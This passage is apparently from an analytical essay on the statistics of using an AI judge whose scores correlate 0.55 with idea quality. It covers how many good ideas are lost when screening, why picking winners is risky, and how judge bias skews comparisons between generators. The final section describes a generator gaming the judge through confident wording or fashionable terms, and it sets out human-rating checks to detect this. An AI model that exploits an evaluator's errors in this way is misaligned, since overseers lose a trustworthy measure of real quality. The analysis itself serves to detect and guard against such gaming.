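Suppose testing suggests that a judge's scores have a correlation of 0.55 with the ideas' true quality, and both follow a bell curve. For an idea whose quality is x standard deviations above average, the chance that the judge puts it in the lower half is:

Φ(−0.55x / √(1 − 0.55²))

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve below z. An idea that barely makes the top tenth has x = 1.28 and a 20% chance of landing in the lower half, while one with x = 2.5 has a 5% chance. The average over the top tenth is 13%. The table gives the share of top-tenth ideas lost for other correlations and cutoffs.

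| Correlation with quality | Discard lowest quarter | Discard lower half | Keep only top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 50% | 90% |
| 0.30 | 11% | 29% | 78% |
| 0.55 | 3% | 13% | 64% |
| 0.80 | under 0.1% | 2% | 44% |

With 1,000 ideas and a correlation of 0.55, discarding the lower half would save people from reading 500 ideas but lose 13 of the best 100. That is a worthwhile tradeoff if the team needs several strong ideas and can generate more, but not if each idea is a grant application that somebody spent months writing.

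The losses could be larger if 0.55 is only the judge's correlation with what raters like. But the bell curve may also overstate them. In the brainwriting study, GPT-4 recognized the worst ideas better than the best ones, and a judge like that would lose fewer good ideas than the table suggests. People can check how many good ideas were lost by reading a random sample of the discarded ones.

### Three harder uses

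Picking a single winner is much harder for the same judge. Among 100 ideas, its top choice would be the best one only about one time in eight, and would be in the top tenth a little more than half the time. The winner's score would also overstate its quality. On average, the score would be 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but the idea's quality would be only 1.4 above. It is safer to have the judge shorten the list and let people choose from what remains, because the best of the 100 ideas would survive a cut to 50 about 94% of the time.

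Comparing two idea generators is easier in one way, because the judge's random errors average out over many ideas, and extra ideas cost little to generate. A team would need about 175 ideas from each generator with a perfect judge, and about 580 with this one, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations.

A judge biased toward one generator's style can make a comparison between generators misleading. Suppose two generators are equally good, but the judge's scores favor the first by 0.2 standard deviations. With 1,000 ideas from each, the standard error of the difference is 0.045, so the team would wrongly conclude with great confidence that the first generator is better. The same bias would do less harm in screening. If the team pooled both sets and discarded the half with the lowest judge scores, it would lose about 11% of the best ideas from the favored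 generator and 16% from the other. Before comparing generators, the team should have people rate a sample from each and check whether the gap between the judge's scores and theirs is the same for both.

Training a generator to earn high scores from the judge is the riskiest use. Measured in standard deviations, this judge's score is 0.55 × quality + 0.84 × other factors, which are unrelated to quality in the ideas tested. Some of these factors are random noise, but others may be features a generator can learn to produce, such as confident wording or fashionable terms. If all of them were learnable, and as easy to change as quality, only about 30% of the initial rise in scores would come from better ideas. The share could be smaller, because better ideas are probably harder to produce than confident wording.

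The correlation of 0.55 was also measured on ideas written before training, so it may not hold for ideas written afterward. After each round of training, people who haven't seen the judge's scores should rate a mix of new and old ideas. The old ideas serve the same purpose as the control ideas in the Duke study. If the judge's scores keep rising while people's ratings stay flat, the generator is probably exploiting the judge's errors, and more training will make that worse.
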